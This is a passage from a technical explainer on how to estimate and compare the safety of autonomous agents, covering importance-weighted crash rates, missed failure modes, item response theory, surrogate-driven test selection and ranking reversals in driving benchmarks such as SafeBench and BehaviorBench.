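Weighting also lets testers compare agents that faced different mixes of scenarios. Suppose a tester runs A on a test with 90 percent hazardous scenarios and B on one with 20 percent. A crashes in 9 percent of runs and B in 6 percent. A crash has a weight of 0.02/0.9 in A's test and 0.02/0.2 in B's, so the weighted rates are again 0.2 and 0.6 percent. A is clearly safer, even though its unweighted crash rate is higher.

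Agents can face different mixes of scenarios even in the same test environment. In the motorway simulation, the traffic's next dangerous move depends on the tested car's position, which results from the car's own decisions. The program changed 6.5 moves per mile around the rule-based car and 5.4 around the trained one. The raw crash rates therefore reflect how often the program changed the traffic's moves around each car, as well as how well each car drove.

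Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, report a case in which weighting reversed the order of two agents. The researchers tested emergency software that takes over when a crash is near, using it with two driving policies in unusually aggressive traffic. One policy stays in its lane and follows the car ahead, while the other, which is more human-like, also changes lanes.

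| Emergency software | Driving policy | Raw collisions per 1,000 km | Weighted collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method | Stays in lane | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| Existing method | Changes lanes | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| New method | Stays in lane | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| New method | Changes lanes | 10.6 | 1.4 |

The 9.2 comes from the reported 66 collisions in 7,194 kilometres; the paper prints 8.2. With either kind of emergency software, the policy that changes lanes had more collisions in the aggressive test but a lower weighted rate. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to this policy's tendency to choose emptier lanes.

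This example shows how misleading raw rates can be, but it is weaker evidence about which policy is safer. The weighted rates come without margins of error, and each is based on about 100 collisions or fewer, with unequal weights. The simulated drivers also tried to keep a gap of only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to the car ahead. If the test contained no calmer drivers, the weighted rates leave out every collision that would happen around such drivers.

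### What if the test misses half of the failures?

Suppose the only hazards are cyclists from the left and cyclists from the right, and each kind makes up 1 percent of ordinary scenarios. B crashes in 30 percent of the scenarios of each kind, so its true collision rate is 0.6 percent. Of the two hazards, the test generator has learned to produce only cyclists from the left, and they make up half of the test.

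B now crashes in 15 percent of test runs, and each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated rate is therefore 0.3 percent, half the true value. After 10,000 runs, the tester has seen about 1,500 crashes and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.31 percent. More runs would narrow the interval around 0.3 percent without correcting the error.

A standard check would probably miss the problem. If a test covers every ordinary scenario, the weights of all runs, including those without a crash, should average 1. Here they average 0.99, because the missing cyclists make up 1 percent of ordinary scenarios. Even with 10,000 runs, chance could easily explain that shortfall.

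If a test misses half of each agent's crashes, it still ranks the two agents correctly. But if each agent has trouble with cyclists from a different side, the ranking can still be wrong after weighting.

Such errors have occurred in published experiments. Yang and colleagues tested a car in simulated overtaking and chose dangerous traffic moves using a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car. Their estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate in ordinary traffic. The surrogate got safely through some situations in which the car crashed, so the test rarely produced those situations.

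Training the test can cause the same problem. In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues also tried a version in which the traffic network learned only from situations it was currently producing. The tested car crashed more and more often during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. This happened because the network rarely produced the crashes it most needed to learn from. The researchers fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate traffic policy that stayed the same throughout.

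In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) track how much data supports each part of the learned model, so that a failure search can allow for gaps in the data instead of staying near known failures. They demonstrated this on a grid much simpler than city traffic.

### Guarding against missed failures

Mixing some ordinary scenarios into the test makes the estimate unbiased again, which is the purpose of ε in the motorway simulation. But an unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the tester of B draws 10 percent of runs from ordinary scenarios and the rest from the faulty generator. A cyclist coming from the right then appears about once in 1,000 runs, and a crash with one has a weight of 10.

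In a test of 1,000 runs, there is a 74 percent chance that B never crashes with a cyclist from the right. The estimate is then near 0.3 percent. A single such crash raises it to about 1.3 percent. The average over many tests is the correct 0.6 percent, but most tests give about half of that. The tester needs about 10,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of these crashes.

Using several surrogates deals with the cause more directly, because one may crash where another doesn't. When Yang and colleagues divided the test equally among three surrogates, the estimates for all three tested cars agreed with those from ordinary traffic. One of the cars, a reinforcement-learning agent trained with PPO, needed 5.74 million tests instead of 157 million.

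Their full method adapts the mix to each car. It runs a few tens of thousands of preliminary tests, compares the car's crashes with what each surrogate predicts, and gives larger shares to the surrogates whose predictions match best. For the PPO agent, the shares became 65, 2 and 33 percent, and the number of tests fell to 3.67 million. Across the three cars, the adapted mix needed 22 to 38 percent fewer tests than equal shares.

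The gain is modest and comes with some added risk. If only the surrogate with the 2 percent share crashes in some situation, the adapted test will target that situation much less often than it would with equal shares. A tester who mainly worries about unknown failures may prefer to keep the shares equal and do the extra runs.

Uesato and colleagues design the predictor to be somewhat conservative. It learns from weaker agents, so it usually overestimates risk, which is safer than underestimating it. For the humanoid, it also predicts a higher risk for starting poses unlike any in its training data, so the test uses them more often.

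Researchers can check whether these precautions work by comparing the weighted estimate with the failure rate in a very long ordinary test. Uesato and colleagues used 20 million ordinary episodes for the humanoid, and the 2023 traffic study used 234 million. People testing a new agent want to avoid running such a long test, but an estimate that was accurate for one agent may not be accurate for the next.

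A safeguard that requires less testing is to run an ordinary test of the same size alongside the weighted one. Uesato and colleagues suggest using the ordinary estimate if that test finds at least several failures, and the weighted estimate otherwise. This at most doubles the amount of testing. But for very reliable agents, the ordinary test will probably find no failures. If the humanoid completed 15,000 ordinary episodes without a fall, we could only exclude failure rates above 1 in 5,000, using the rule of three. If the weighted estimate were 1 in 110,000, the true rate could still be up to 22 times higher because of missed failures.

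## When does a harder test set fail to separate agents?

A tester learns as little about which agent is safer when every agent crashes in a scenario as when every agent gets through it. Making a test harder therefore helps separate agents only up to a point. A scenario's difficulty is how often agents fail in it, and its discrimination is how well it shows differences between them. The hardest scenarios often have very low discrimination.

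### Counting the pairs that a scenario separates

Suppose *m* agents each run a scenario once and *k* of them fail. The result distinguishes each agent that fails from each agent that passes, so the scenario separates *k* × (*m* − *k*) pairs. Four agents form six pairs:

| Agents that fail | Pairs separated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 |

Difficulty increases down the table, but the number of separated pairs peaks in the middle. For any number of agents, the most pairs are separated when about half the agents fail.

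Differences between agents can also cancel out across scenarios. Suppose agents 1 and 2 fail in one scenario and agents 1 and 3 fail in another. Each scenario separates agents 2 and 3, but in opposite directions, so the two agents get the same score.

The count also treats each result as certain. When chance affects the runs, it is more useful to ask how many runs the tester needs. In the earlier example, agent A crashed in 10 percent of hazardous scenarios and agent B in 30 percent. The odds of a crash are the chance of crashing divided by the chance of not crashing, and B's odds were about 3.9 times A's. Suppose this ratio stays the same as the scenarios become more severe. The planning formula used earlier then gives:

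| Collision rate of A | Collision rate of B | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.75% | About 480 |
| 10% | 30% | About 59 |
| 34% | 66% | About 33 |
| 90% | 97% | About 180 |
| 99% | 99.7% | About 1,800 |

If agent A crashes in 90 percent of runs, the test produces plenty of failures to study, but comparing the agents takes three times as many runs as it would if A crashed in 10 percent.

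### Item response theory

Designers of school exams have long had the same problem with questions that are too easy or too hard. Their standard tool is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the properties of its questions together. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that an agent passes a scenario is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

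where *θ* is the agent's ability, *b* is the scenario's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Take a scenario with a difficulty of 0 and two agents with abilities of 1 and −1. If *a* is 3, they pass 95 and 5 percent of the time. If *a* is 0.2, they pass 55 and 45 percent of the time, although the scenario is exactly as difficult as before.

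The information one run gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *a*² × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of passing. For a given *a*, this is largest when *p* is one half, as with the pair count. A tester can use the formula to choose scenarios one at a time. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes a version for language-model agents that always picks the task expected to give the most information, then updates the ability estimate from the result.

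With only a few agents, a tester can instead calculate a discrimination index, which is the correlation between the agents' results on one scenario and their total scores on all the others. A value near 1 means that agents that do well on the other scenarios also do well on that one. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the index to 30 scenarios for language models and rates 23 of them excellent, meaning 0.4 or higher. But the calculation used only seven models, and with so few, a scenario unrelated to ability would reach 0.4 by chance nearly one time in five.

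Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter model to about 40 game-playing techniques, most of them based on reinforcement learning. They used published results on 49 Atari games and counted a score at or above human level as a pass. They had to leave out eight games because the model can't be fitted when every technique gets the same result on a game. No technique reached human level in seven of these games, and every technique did in the other.

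Of the other 41 games, 37 had positive discrimination. In the remaining four, weaker techniques tended to do better than stronger ones. One of these was Tennis, which had the highest estimated difficulty of all. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that an agent can avoid a bad score in Tennis by never serving, whereas earning points takes elaborate behaviour. Similarly, a car that hardly moves can have fewer collisions than one that drives better.

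These estimates are for whole games, not for individual scenarios within one task. They also depend on which agents take part. If the tester adds stronger agents, nearly every agent may pass a game that separated the original group.

Item response theory could also help when agents have not all faced the same scenarios. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated ten self-driving systems, one of which faced only the easiest roads and another only the hardest. Ranking the systems by average score gave a correlation of 0.916 with the true order, while item response theory recovered the order exactly. This is weak evidence, because Kang generated the data from the model that item response theory assumes. That model gives each agent a single ability, so it doesn't fit an agent that handles cyclists from the left well and cyclists from the right badly.

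### Do medium-difficulty tasks rank agents better?

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested the idea on language-model agents that do tasks such as programming and web browsing. Using published results from eight benchmarks, Ndzomga selected tasks based on one group of agents, then checked whether other agents ranked in the same order on those tasks as on the full benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relation.

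| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Passed by 30 to 70 percent of agents | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The hardest tasks were much worse at ranking agents than a random selection of the same size. The easiest tasks ranked agents well mainly because the benchmarks were hard. Several benchmarks had few easy tasks, so the easiest selection largely overlapped with the medium one. On USACO, a set of programming problems where the two selections overlapped by only 14 percent, the medium tasks ranked agents clearly better than the easiest ones.

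Part of this result follows from how the study measures success. A task that every agent fails adds nothing to the differences between their scores on the full benchmark, so dropping it can't change their ranking. The study therefore shows that medium tasks can replace a larger test, but not that the larger test ranks agents correctly.

The rule is also hard to apply to safe agents. If each agent crashes in 1 percent of scenarios, there may be hardly any scenarios that half of the agents fail. Ndzomga found a similar shortage in SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, where only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle range and the method became unstable. A tester of driving agents can at least create scenarios of medium difficulty, for example by adjusting how far ahead another car cuts in.

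### Scenarios that no agent could pass

A scenario cannot separate agents if the collision is unavoidable, as in the infeasible cut-ins described earlier, because every agent crashes. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that including such crashes makes it hard to tell difficulty from physical impossibility, so it is unclear whether they reveal any fault in the driving system.

Their generator calculates whether a crash was avoidable. At each moment, it compares the gap between the tested car and the other vehicle with the distance they would need if both reacted instantly and braked as hard as possible. It then allows for how far the tested car could move aside in the time left. A separate network estimates how likely that car is to crash. The generator looks for scenarios where a crash is physically avoidable but the tested car is still at risk of one.

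A test can still be hard when all its scenarios are avoidable. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) compares two driving programs, Flow Planner and Diffusion Planner, on avoidable scenarios in which the car ahead brakes. With the generator's default setting, Flow Planner failed in 14 percent of 82 cases and Diffusion Planner in 9 percent. A harder setting raised the rates to 57 and 28 percent. By the planning formula, this wider gap reduces the number of runs needed to tell the programs apart from about 630 per program to about 42.

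Those scenarios were harder, but not nearly hard enough to make both programs fail every time. Almost all the failures were collisions in which the tested car was at fault, so the wider gap probably reflects a real difference in how the two programs respond to braking.

### Choosing tests with a panel of policies

Finding an agent that passes a scenario is a more direct way to show that the scenario is solvable. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses this check in a method for choosing tests that are difficult for agents in general. Most methods for testing reinforcement-learning policies search for failures of one policy. Developers usually train many policies, with different settings and random variation in training, and a new search for each takes a lot of computing.

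A test case in their method is a moment in a game, together with a number that fixes all later random events. Each policy always takes the action it rates most likely, so rerunning a test gives the same result. The method handles each candidate as follows:

1. Every policy in a selection panel plays on from that moment.
2. If all of them fail, the candidate scores 0. Otherwise, its difficulty score is the share of policies that fail.
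3. The method places the candidate in a cell of a two-dimensional grid, called the archive. One axis measures how differently the policies play on from that moment, and the other measures how confident they are in their choice of action.
4. If the cell is empty or holds an easier test case, the candidate takes its place.

The archive keeps the suite varied because near-identical tests usually compete for the same cell. Without the archive, the method could fill the suite with hundreds of slight variations on one difficult moment.

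Betten and colleagues tried the method on small versions of four Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained more than 100 policies per game with PPO and ranked them by average reward. They assigned the best policies alternately to a selection panel and an evaluation group, so the two were about equally strong. In the main experiment, they used 15 policies to select the tests and ran 20 others on those tests.

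A policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. This measures whether it can survive immediate danger, not whether it plays well. A policy passes if it makes a fatal mistake but survives until step 11, or if it starts in a position where it will lose at step 11 whatever it does.

The candidate test cases came from two sources. MDPFuzz, an existing program, searched for failures of the best policy alone. A genetic algorithm repeatedly made small random changes to archived test cases and kept those that scored well, so it was already searching for cases that were difficult for the whole panel. For each source, the researchers compared a suite chosen using one policy with a suite chosen using all 15.

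| Game | Failure rate, MDPFuzz candidates chosen with one policy | Increase with 15 policies, MDPFuzz | Increase with 15 policies, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | 5 points | 23 points |
| Breakout | 24% | 17 points | 15 points |
| Seaquest | 50% | 11 points | 14 points |
| Space Invaders | 88% | 6 points | 6 points |

The rates are averages over the 20 evaluation policies. The panel chose harder tests in every game, and the increases are meaningful because the evaluation policies were not used to choose the tests.

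About 40 to 90 percent of the candidate tests, depending on the game and the source, were confirmed solvable because at least one policy passed them. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest were impossible, since the policies were strong. But all of the policies used the same training method, so they may share a weakness that a different kind of agent would not have. Discarding the tests that every policy failed loses no information for comparing these policies, but it could remove the tests on which a better agent would stand out.

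Ruan and colleagues' calculation can have the opposite error, keeping a scenario that only a driver with instant reactions could avoid. A tester could use both checks and examine the scenarios where their results differ.

### Why the difficulty score is a poor guide to separation

A test gets the highest possible difficulty score when all but one of the policies fail it. With 15 policies, such a test separates 14 of the 105 pairs. A test that seven or eight policies fail separates 56 pairs, but its difficulty score is only about half as high, so the archive replaces it as soon as a harder test falls in the same cell.

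As the panel grows, the highest-scoring tests separate a smaller share of the pairs of policies. With two or three policies, a test with the highest score also separates as many pairs as possible. With 20, it separates 19 pairs, while a test that half of them fail separates 100. Betten and colleagues found that selecting tests with a larger panel yielded more difficult ones, but each added policy brought a smaller gain, and the computation required grew in proportion to the panel's size.

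In an extreme case, the researchers ignored the archive and kept the 2,500 test cases with the highest scores. In Asterix, the evaluation policies failed these tests 95 percent of the time, and a single policy accounted for 91 percent of all the passes. That policy must have passed about nine tests in ten, while the other 19 passed about one in 200 on average. The suite clearly separated one policy from the rest but gave almost no information about the order of the other 19, which form 171 of the 190 pairs.

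With the archive, the passes in Asterix were spread almost evenly over the policies. Betten and colleagues treat this as a sign of variety, which makes sense for finding common weaknesses. But if the passes were perfectly even, all 20 policies would have the same score and could not be ranked. Totals can tie even when each test separates many pairs, as with agents 2 and 3 in the earlier example. The policies were similar in strength, so a near tie might be the correct result.

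A tester could adapt the method to compare agents by keeping the archive and replacing the difficulty score with *k*(*m* − *k*). This would favour tests that about half the panel fails and still reject those that every policy fails. The tester should also check the discrimination index, because the pair count doesn't distinguish a test that only the weaker agents pass from one that only the stronger agents pass.

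### Tests built against one agent

Many methods generate scenarios against a single surrogate agent, and how often those scenarios make other agents fail varies greatly. When Betten and colleagues used one policy to guide the search, the scenarios they found in Space Invaders caused about 88 percent of the evaluation policies to fail on average, compared with only about 25 percent in Breakout.

A high rate of failures carrying over between policies means that the tests expose shared weaknesses, but failures that every policy shares can't help to rank them. If 18 of 20 policies fail a test, it separates 36 pairs, whereas a test that five of them fail separates 75.

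The Breakout tests are failures found by running one policy, so that policy fails all of them, while similar policies fail about a quarter. In the MDPFuzz experiment, that policy had the highest average reward. If a tester used its failures to compare policies, the best scorer in ordinary play would come last.

The same bias affects agents that resemble the surrogate. Suppose agents C and D and the surrogate each crash in 10 of 100 hazardous scenarios. C crashes in eight of the same scenarios as the surrogate, and D in two. On a test made from the ten scenarios where the surrogate crashed, C crashes 80 percent of the time and D 20 percent, although they are equally safe over the full 100.

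The overlap between agents' failures depends partly on the task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared agents trained with different algorithms on tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Agents on the same task tended to fail in the same large blocks of starting conditions, often near the edge of the allowed range, but they also had scattered failures outside those blocks. A surrogate should find the shared blocks well but be much worse at finding other agents' scattered failures.

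Robot tests measure more clearly how resemblance matters. In *ManiLadder*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) created 112 tasks for simulated robot arms and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. They adjusted each task until the success rate of one small reference policy, trained to imitate 20 demonstrations of each task, fell in the intended range. They then measured how well this order of difficulty held in new tests.

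| Agent used to measure difficulty again | Rank correlation with the original order | Tasks that stayed at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy, retrained three times | 0.958 | 96% |
| A larger policy that also learns by imitation | 0.828 | 73% |
| A language model that writes control programs | 0.605 | 61% |

The less an agent resembled the reference policy, the less its hard tasks matched the reference policy's. On stacking six blocks, the language model's programs succeeded every time, while neither imitation policy succeeded in more than 8 percent of runs. The programs did badly on some tasks that were easy for the imitation policies. Some of this difference comes from the test conditions, because the language model had 20 practice runs per task and information about the arm's position that the imitation policies lacked.

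A surrogate can also bias a test in favour of agents like itself. Gao and colleagues count an agent as attaining a level if it succeeds at least half the time on at least 80 percent of the tasks in that level and every level below. The levels were defined by the reference policy's success rates. The lowest contains tasks on which that policy had succeeded at least 60 percent of the time, so it was practically certain to attain that level. The language model did not, so it looks less capable than the reference policy on this measure, even though it had higher average success rates than both imitation policies on the three harder levels.

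Choosing only solvable scenarios can have a similar effect. If solvability is tested with a panel of PPO policies, the filter keeps scenarios that only PPO policies can pass and discards those that only other kinds of agent can pass.

### Can a tester remove the bias?

Choosing scenarios with a varied panel of agents is probably the best remedy, because a scenario then can't count as hard just by exploiting one agent's habits. The driving benchmark SafeBench also uses several agents to select its scenarios. The variety of the agents matters as well as their number. Betten and colleagues' 15 policies differed only through chance in training, so they may have been less varied than three agents trained with different algorithms. If a panel contains 12 PPO agents and three others, the tester can average the results within each type of agent before combining them, so that the PPO results don't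 dominate the selection of hard scenarios.

Holding some agents out of the selection shows whether the chosen scenarios work on agents that weren't used to choose them. It also prevents an unfair comparison between those agents and the ones that were used. But a held-out agent of the same type as the panel can't reveal a bias in favour of that type. The 20 evaluation policies in the Atari experiment were all trained with PPO, so their results are weak evidence of how DQN or a planning program would do on the same tests. ManiLadder's comparison with the language model is a stronger check because that agent works so differently from the reference policy.

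Another precaution is to give every agent the same fixed test set. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate scenario generator for each combination of driving programs, because each program may fail in different ways. This is a sensible way to find an individual program's failures, but the number of crashes then depends partly on how well each generator learned, so collision rates from different generators are not comparable without importance weights.

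Testing every agent on the same fixed set of scenarios lets the tester compare agents scenario by scenario, but it doesn't remove any bias in how the scenarios were chosen. If the scenarios all came from one surrogate's failures, the test is still unfair for all of the agents.

Fixed test sets also become less able to separate agents over time. Developers may train their agents on the published scenarios, and as agents improve, nearly all of them pass scenarios that half once failed. Ndzomga found that the quality of task selection declined over about three and a half months as new agents arrived, and recommends occasionally running the full benchmark to check that the ranking still holds. Safety testers could do this by running new agents on a sample of scenarios that played no part in the original selection.

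## Does the ranking of agents change between ordinary and hard scenarios?

The agent that leads on ordinary scenarios does not always lead on hard ones, and several driving studies report agents changing rank between the two. Some of these reversals are clear, but others come from near ties, from how researchers picked the hard scenarios, or from a score that includes many factors besides collisions.

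### An early case: SafeBench

In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained four reinforcement-learning agents in ordinary simulated traffic and tested them in CARLA on ordinary and dangerous scenarios. The dangerous scenarios cover eight situations, such as another car running a red light, from the US road-safety regulator's list of common pre-crash events. Four generators produced variations of each situation on ten routes. One changed the starting positions of other road users, another changed their paths, a third followed hand-written rules, and the last searched for dangerous paths under realistic constraints. The researchers kept 2,352 of the 3,140 variations.

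The ordinary test uses the same eight situations, but the simulator's autopilot drives the other vehicles. This test is therefore neither naturalistic nor a uniform sample.

| Agent | Score, ordinary | Score, dangerous | Collision rate, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 83% |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78% |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60% |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78% |

Collisions make up about half of the score. Running red lights, running stop signs and leaving the road make up another 30 percent, and the rest covers progress and smooth driving.

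PPO rises from third on the ordinary test to first on the dangerous one, and SAC falls from first to last. Both changes are less dramatic than they sound, because SAC, TD3 and PPO are within 0.014 of each other on the ordinary test and Xu and colleagues give no margins of error. The ordinary test may have failed to detect a difference between these three that appeared on the dangerous one.

SAC ranks last by only 0.001 in the table that gives each of the eight situations equal weight. In a second table, which apparently gives every scenario equal weight, SAC leads DDPG by 0.499 to 0.489. It is safest to treat the two as tied on the dangerous test, although the ordinary test separated them by 0.23. DDPG collided slightly less often than SAC but left the road more and completed less of its route, so their similar scores reflect quite different driving.

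The evidence of a reversal is stronger for agents with richer inputs. When the agents received a bird's-eye image of the traffic, SAC led PPO 0.840 to 0.731 on ordinary scenarios but trailed 0.506 to 0.694 on dangerous ones. With a camera image, SAC led 0.812 to 0.613 on ordinary scenarios and trailed 0.504 to 0.589 on dangerous ones. These gaps are large in both directions. But when the extra input was the direction of the route, SAC beat PPO on both tests, so PPO isn't always the better agent in dangerous traffic.

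Across all 11 agents in Xu and colleagues' full results, the rank correlation between ordinary and safety-critical scores is about zero, so an agent's rank on the ordinary test did not predict its rank on the safety-critical one. Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two kinds of performance, but a trade-off would make the correlation clearly negative.

PPO's lead also depends on which dangerous situations are tested. It had the best score in six of the eight situations and the worst in the other two, both of which require the car to steer around something in its lane.

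### How the selection rule may have favoured PPO

Xu and colleagues chose the final scenarios by running four agents with the basic input, apparently the same four as in the table, on every generated scenario. They kept a scenario only if at least two of the four agents collided.

This rule is reasonable for finding weaknesses the agents share but poor for comparing them. It drops scenarios in which only one agent collides, although each of these distinguishes three of the six pairs of agents. It also keeps scenarios in which all four collide, which don't distinguish any pair. All four agents collided in at least 613 of the kept scenarios, or 26 percent.

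The rule also makes an agent look safer if it fails in different scenarios from the others. Suppose three similar agents all collide in the same 40 of 100 scenarios, and a fourth collides in a different 40. All four are equally safe, but the rule keeps only the first 40 scenarios, where the three similar agents always collide and the fourth never does.

PPO may have been that fourth agent. It is the only on-policy agent of the four, while TD3 is a modified version of DDPG. Some of the generators also searched for failures of a surrogate SAC agent. This could help explain why SAC did so badly, because Xu and colleagues had trained the surrogate in the same way as the SAC agent in the table, apart from the random seed.

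The agents that used images were not used to select the scenarios, and PPO still overtook SAC among them. This makes it less likely that selection explains the whole reversal, although scenarios that are hard for one SAC agent may well be hard for another. Scoring all the agents on the full 3,140 scenarios would be a simple check. If PPO's lead shrank a lot, the selection rule would be the likely cause of the reversal.

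### When following the lane is enough

Val14 is a widely used set of 1,118 scenarios in the nuPlan driving benchmark. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue that a car can largely solve it just by following its lane and checking for collisions.

Their main evidence is the success of a rule-based planner called PDM. At each step, PDM generates 15 ways of following the lane at different target speeds, predicts the next four seconds assuming all other road users keep a constant velocity, and picks the highest-scoring option. It can't change lanes, but it scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, ahead of several well-known learned planners.

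*CaRL* (2025) also found a difference of only a point or two on Val14 between very different ways of driving. PDM scored over 92, while the paper's own reinforcement-learning planner scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with traffic that reacts, the best result of any learned planner in the comparison.

Val14 can still identify a poor driving agent. One that Distelzweig and colleagues trained with PPO scored only 67, and much of the shortfall came from rough driving and getting too close to other vehicles. Scores are close to saturation only among the best planners, so the benchmark can't show which of those would cope with a blocked lane or a contested merge.

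### Two sets of recorded scenarios

To test these harder situations, Distelzweig and colleagues built a benchmark called BehaviorBench from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. It has two sets of 1,000 scenarios. Random1k is a uniform sample of the recordings. Interactive1k contains the scenarios with the highest interactivity scores, which depend on six things in the recording:

| What counts | Weight | Full marks at |
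|---|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the car's path | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time steps with less than 3 seconds to collision | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in acceleration, counting more when others are close | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in steering, counting more when others are close | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 metres |

The score is the weighted sum, halved if the car can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes. Suppose two paths cross the car's path, ten road users are nearby, the goal is 50 metres away, and the other items are zero. The sum is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the car only has to drive straight ahead, the score is 0.15.

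No tested agent influences this score, so it avoids the surrogate problem in SafeBench. But it can still favour one agent over another, because it prioritises scenarios with turns and lane changes. PDM can't change lanes, so this selection made it likely to do worse on Interactive1k.

Random1k is easier than Interactive1k, but its scenarios don't appear at the frequencies they have in everyday driving. Distelzweig and colleagues describe the Waymo recordings as rich in interaction, and the simulator also has no traffic lights or stop signs.

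### The reversal between PDM and PPO

In the basic version of both tests, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a target speed and a safe distance from the car ahead.

| Measure | PDM, random | PPO, random | PDM, interactive | PPO, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 63.67 | 58.77 | 23.99 | 46.69 |
| Reached the goal | 67.7% | 92.2% | 24.8% | 80.2% |
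| At-fault collisions | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Left the road | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Comfort score | 89.3 | 26.5 | 90.6 | 27.9 |
| Lane-alignment score | 93.0 | 76.4 | 94.6 | 65.8 |

PDM leads PPO by about 5 points on the random set and trails it by about 23 on the interactive set. No other row of the table changes order. On both sets, PPO reaches its goal more often, while PDM has fewer at-fault collisions and drives more smoothly.

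The scoring formula explains how this can happen. A scenario scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise, its score is

0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring

with each part between 0 and 1. PPO usually finishes but gets only around 0.6 for its driving style, while PDM gets over 0.9 when it finishes at all. On the random set, PDM finishes often enough for its neater driving to put it ahead. On the interactive set it finishes only a quarter of the time, and style can't make up for that.

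Counting only completed drives would therefore put PPO first on both sets, and counting only at-fault collisions would put PDM first on both. The reversal comes from the combined score, not from a change in which agent is safer. The interactive set does make the difference in safety easier to confirm, as a harder test should. By the planning formula used earlier, confirming the gap in collisions would take about 820 runs per agent on the interactive set, compared with about 50,000 on the random set.

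SMART, a planner that learned by imitating recorded traffic, scores 27.72 on the interactive set, ahead of PDM's 23.99, even though it causes a collision in 14.3 percent of scenarios and PDM in only 1.7 percent. PDM mostly gets stuck, and the formula gives a car that waits too long the same zero as a car that crashes. This makes the score a bad way to choose the safer planner, though it may be fair in a contest between planners.

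### What if the other drivers behave differently?

Distelzweig and colleagues repeated both tests with eight kinds of traffic. Besides IDM and replayed human driving, they used SMART, copies of the PPO agent, and a second trained network that can drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or as a mixture of the three. With every kind of traffic, PDM scored higher than PPO on the random set and lower on the interactive set. But PDM's lead on the random set shrank from 4.9 points with IDM to 0.8 with cautious drivers, which is practically a tie.

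The other drivers had a much larger effect on collisions. These are the at-fault rates on the interactive set:

| Other vehicles | PDM | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the PPO agent | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| IDM | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| SMART | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Replayed human drivers | 3.1% | 21.2% |

The PPO agent learned by self-play, in which copies of the same agent control every vehicle. It hardly ever caused a crash among its own copies, but its collision rate was 42 times higher among replayed drivers. Those drivers can't react, so a car that relies on others to make room will sometimes hit them. The at-fault rule doesn't remove these collisions, though it does remove most cases in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind.

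More training did not fix the agent's weakness. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the agent at different points in a training run of 100 billion steps. Its collision rate stayed near zero in PPO traffic, where the other cars are copies of the agent, but the rate in IDM traffic remained about ten times higher and didn't steadily improve. A tester who used only PPO traffic would have missed this.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) changed the traffic in nuPlan's existing scenarios. In the original benchmark, reactive vehicles use IDM and follow the centre of their lane (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). *nuPlan-R* replaced the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car with ones controlled by a learned model. On a hard set called Test14-Hard, PDM's score fell from 75 to 67, while the score of PlanTF, a planner that learned by imitation, rose from 60 to 73. Diffusion-Planner,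 another learned planner, rose from 69 to 76. Both overtook PDM on this set, but PDM stayed ahead on a random set.

Peng and colleagues think the new ranking is fairer to the learned planners, and their simulated traffic is closer to recorded traffic than IDM traffic is. But planners may do better in traffic that behaves like them. PDM builds its options from the same rule that drives the IDM vehicles, so it may be unusually good at predicting them. Learned planners could have a similar advantage among vehicles that learned from human driving.

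Test14-Hard also shows that an agent can outrank others on scenarios chosen because it did badly in them. It consists of the scenarios in which PDM did worst, but PDM still beat both learned planners as long as the other vehicles used IDM.

### Short encounters and long drives

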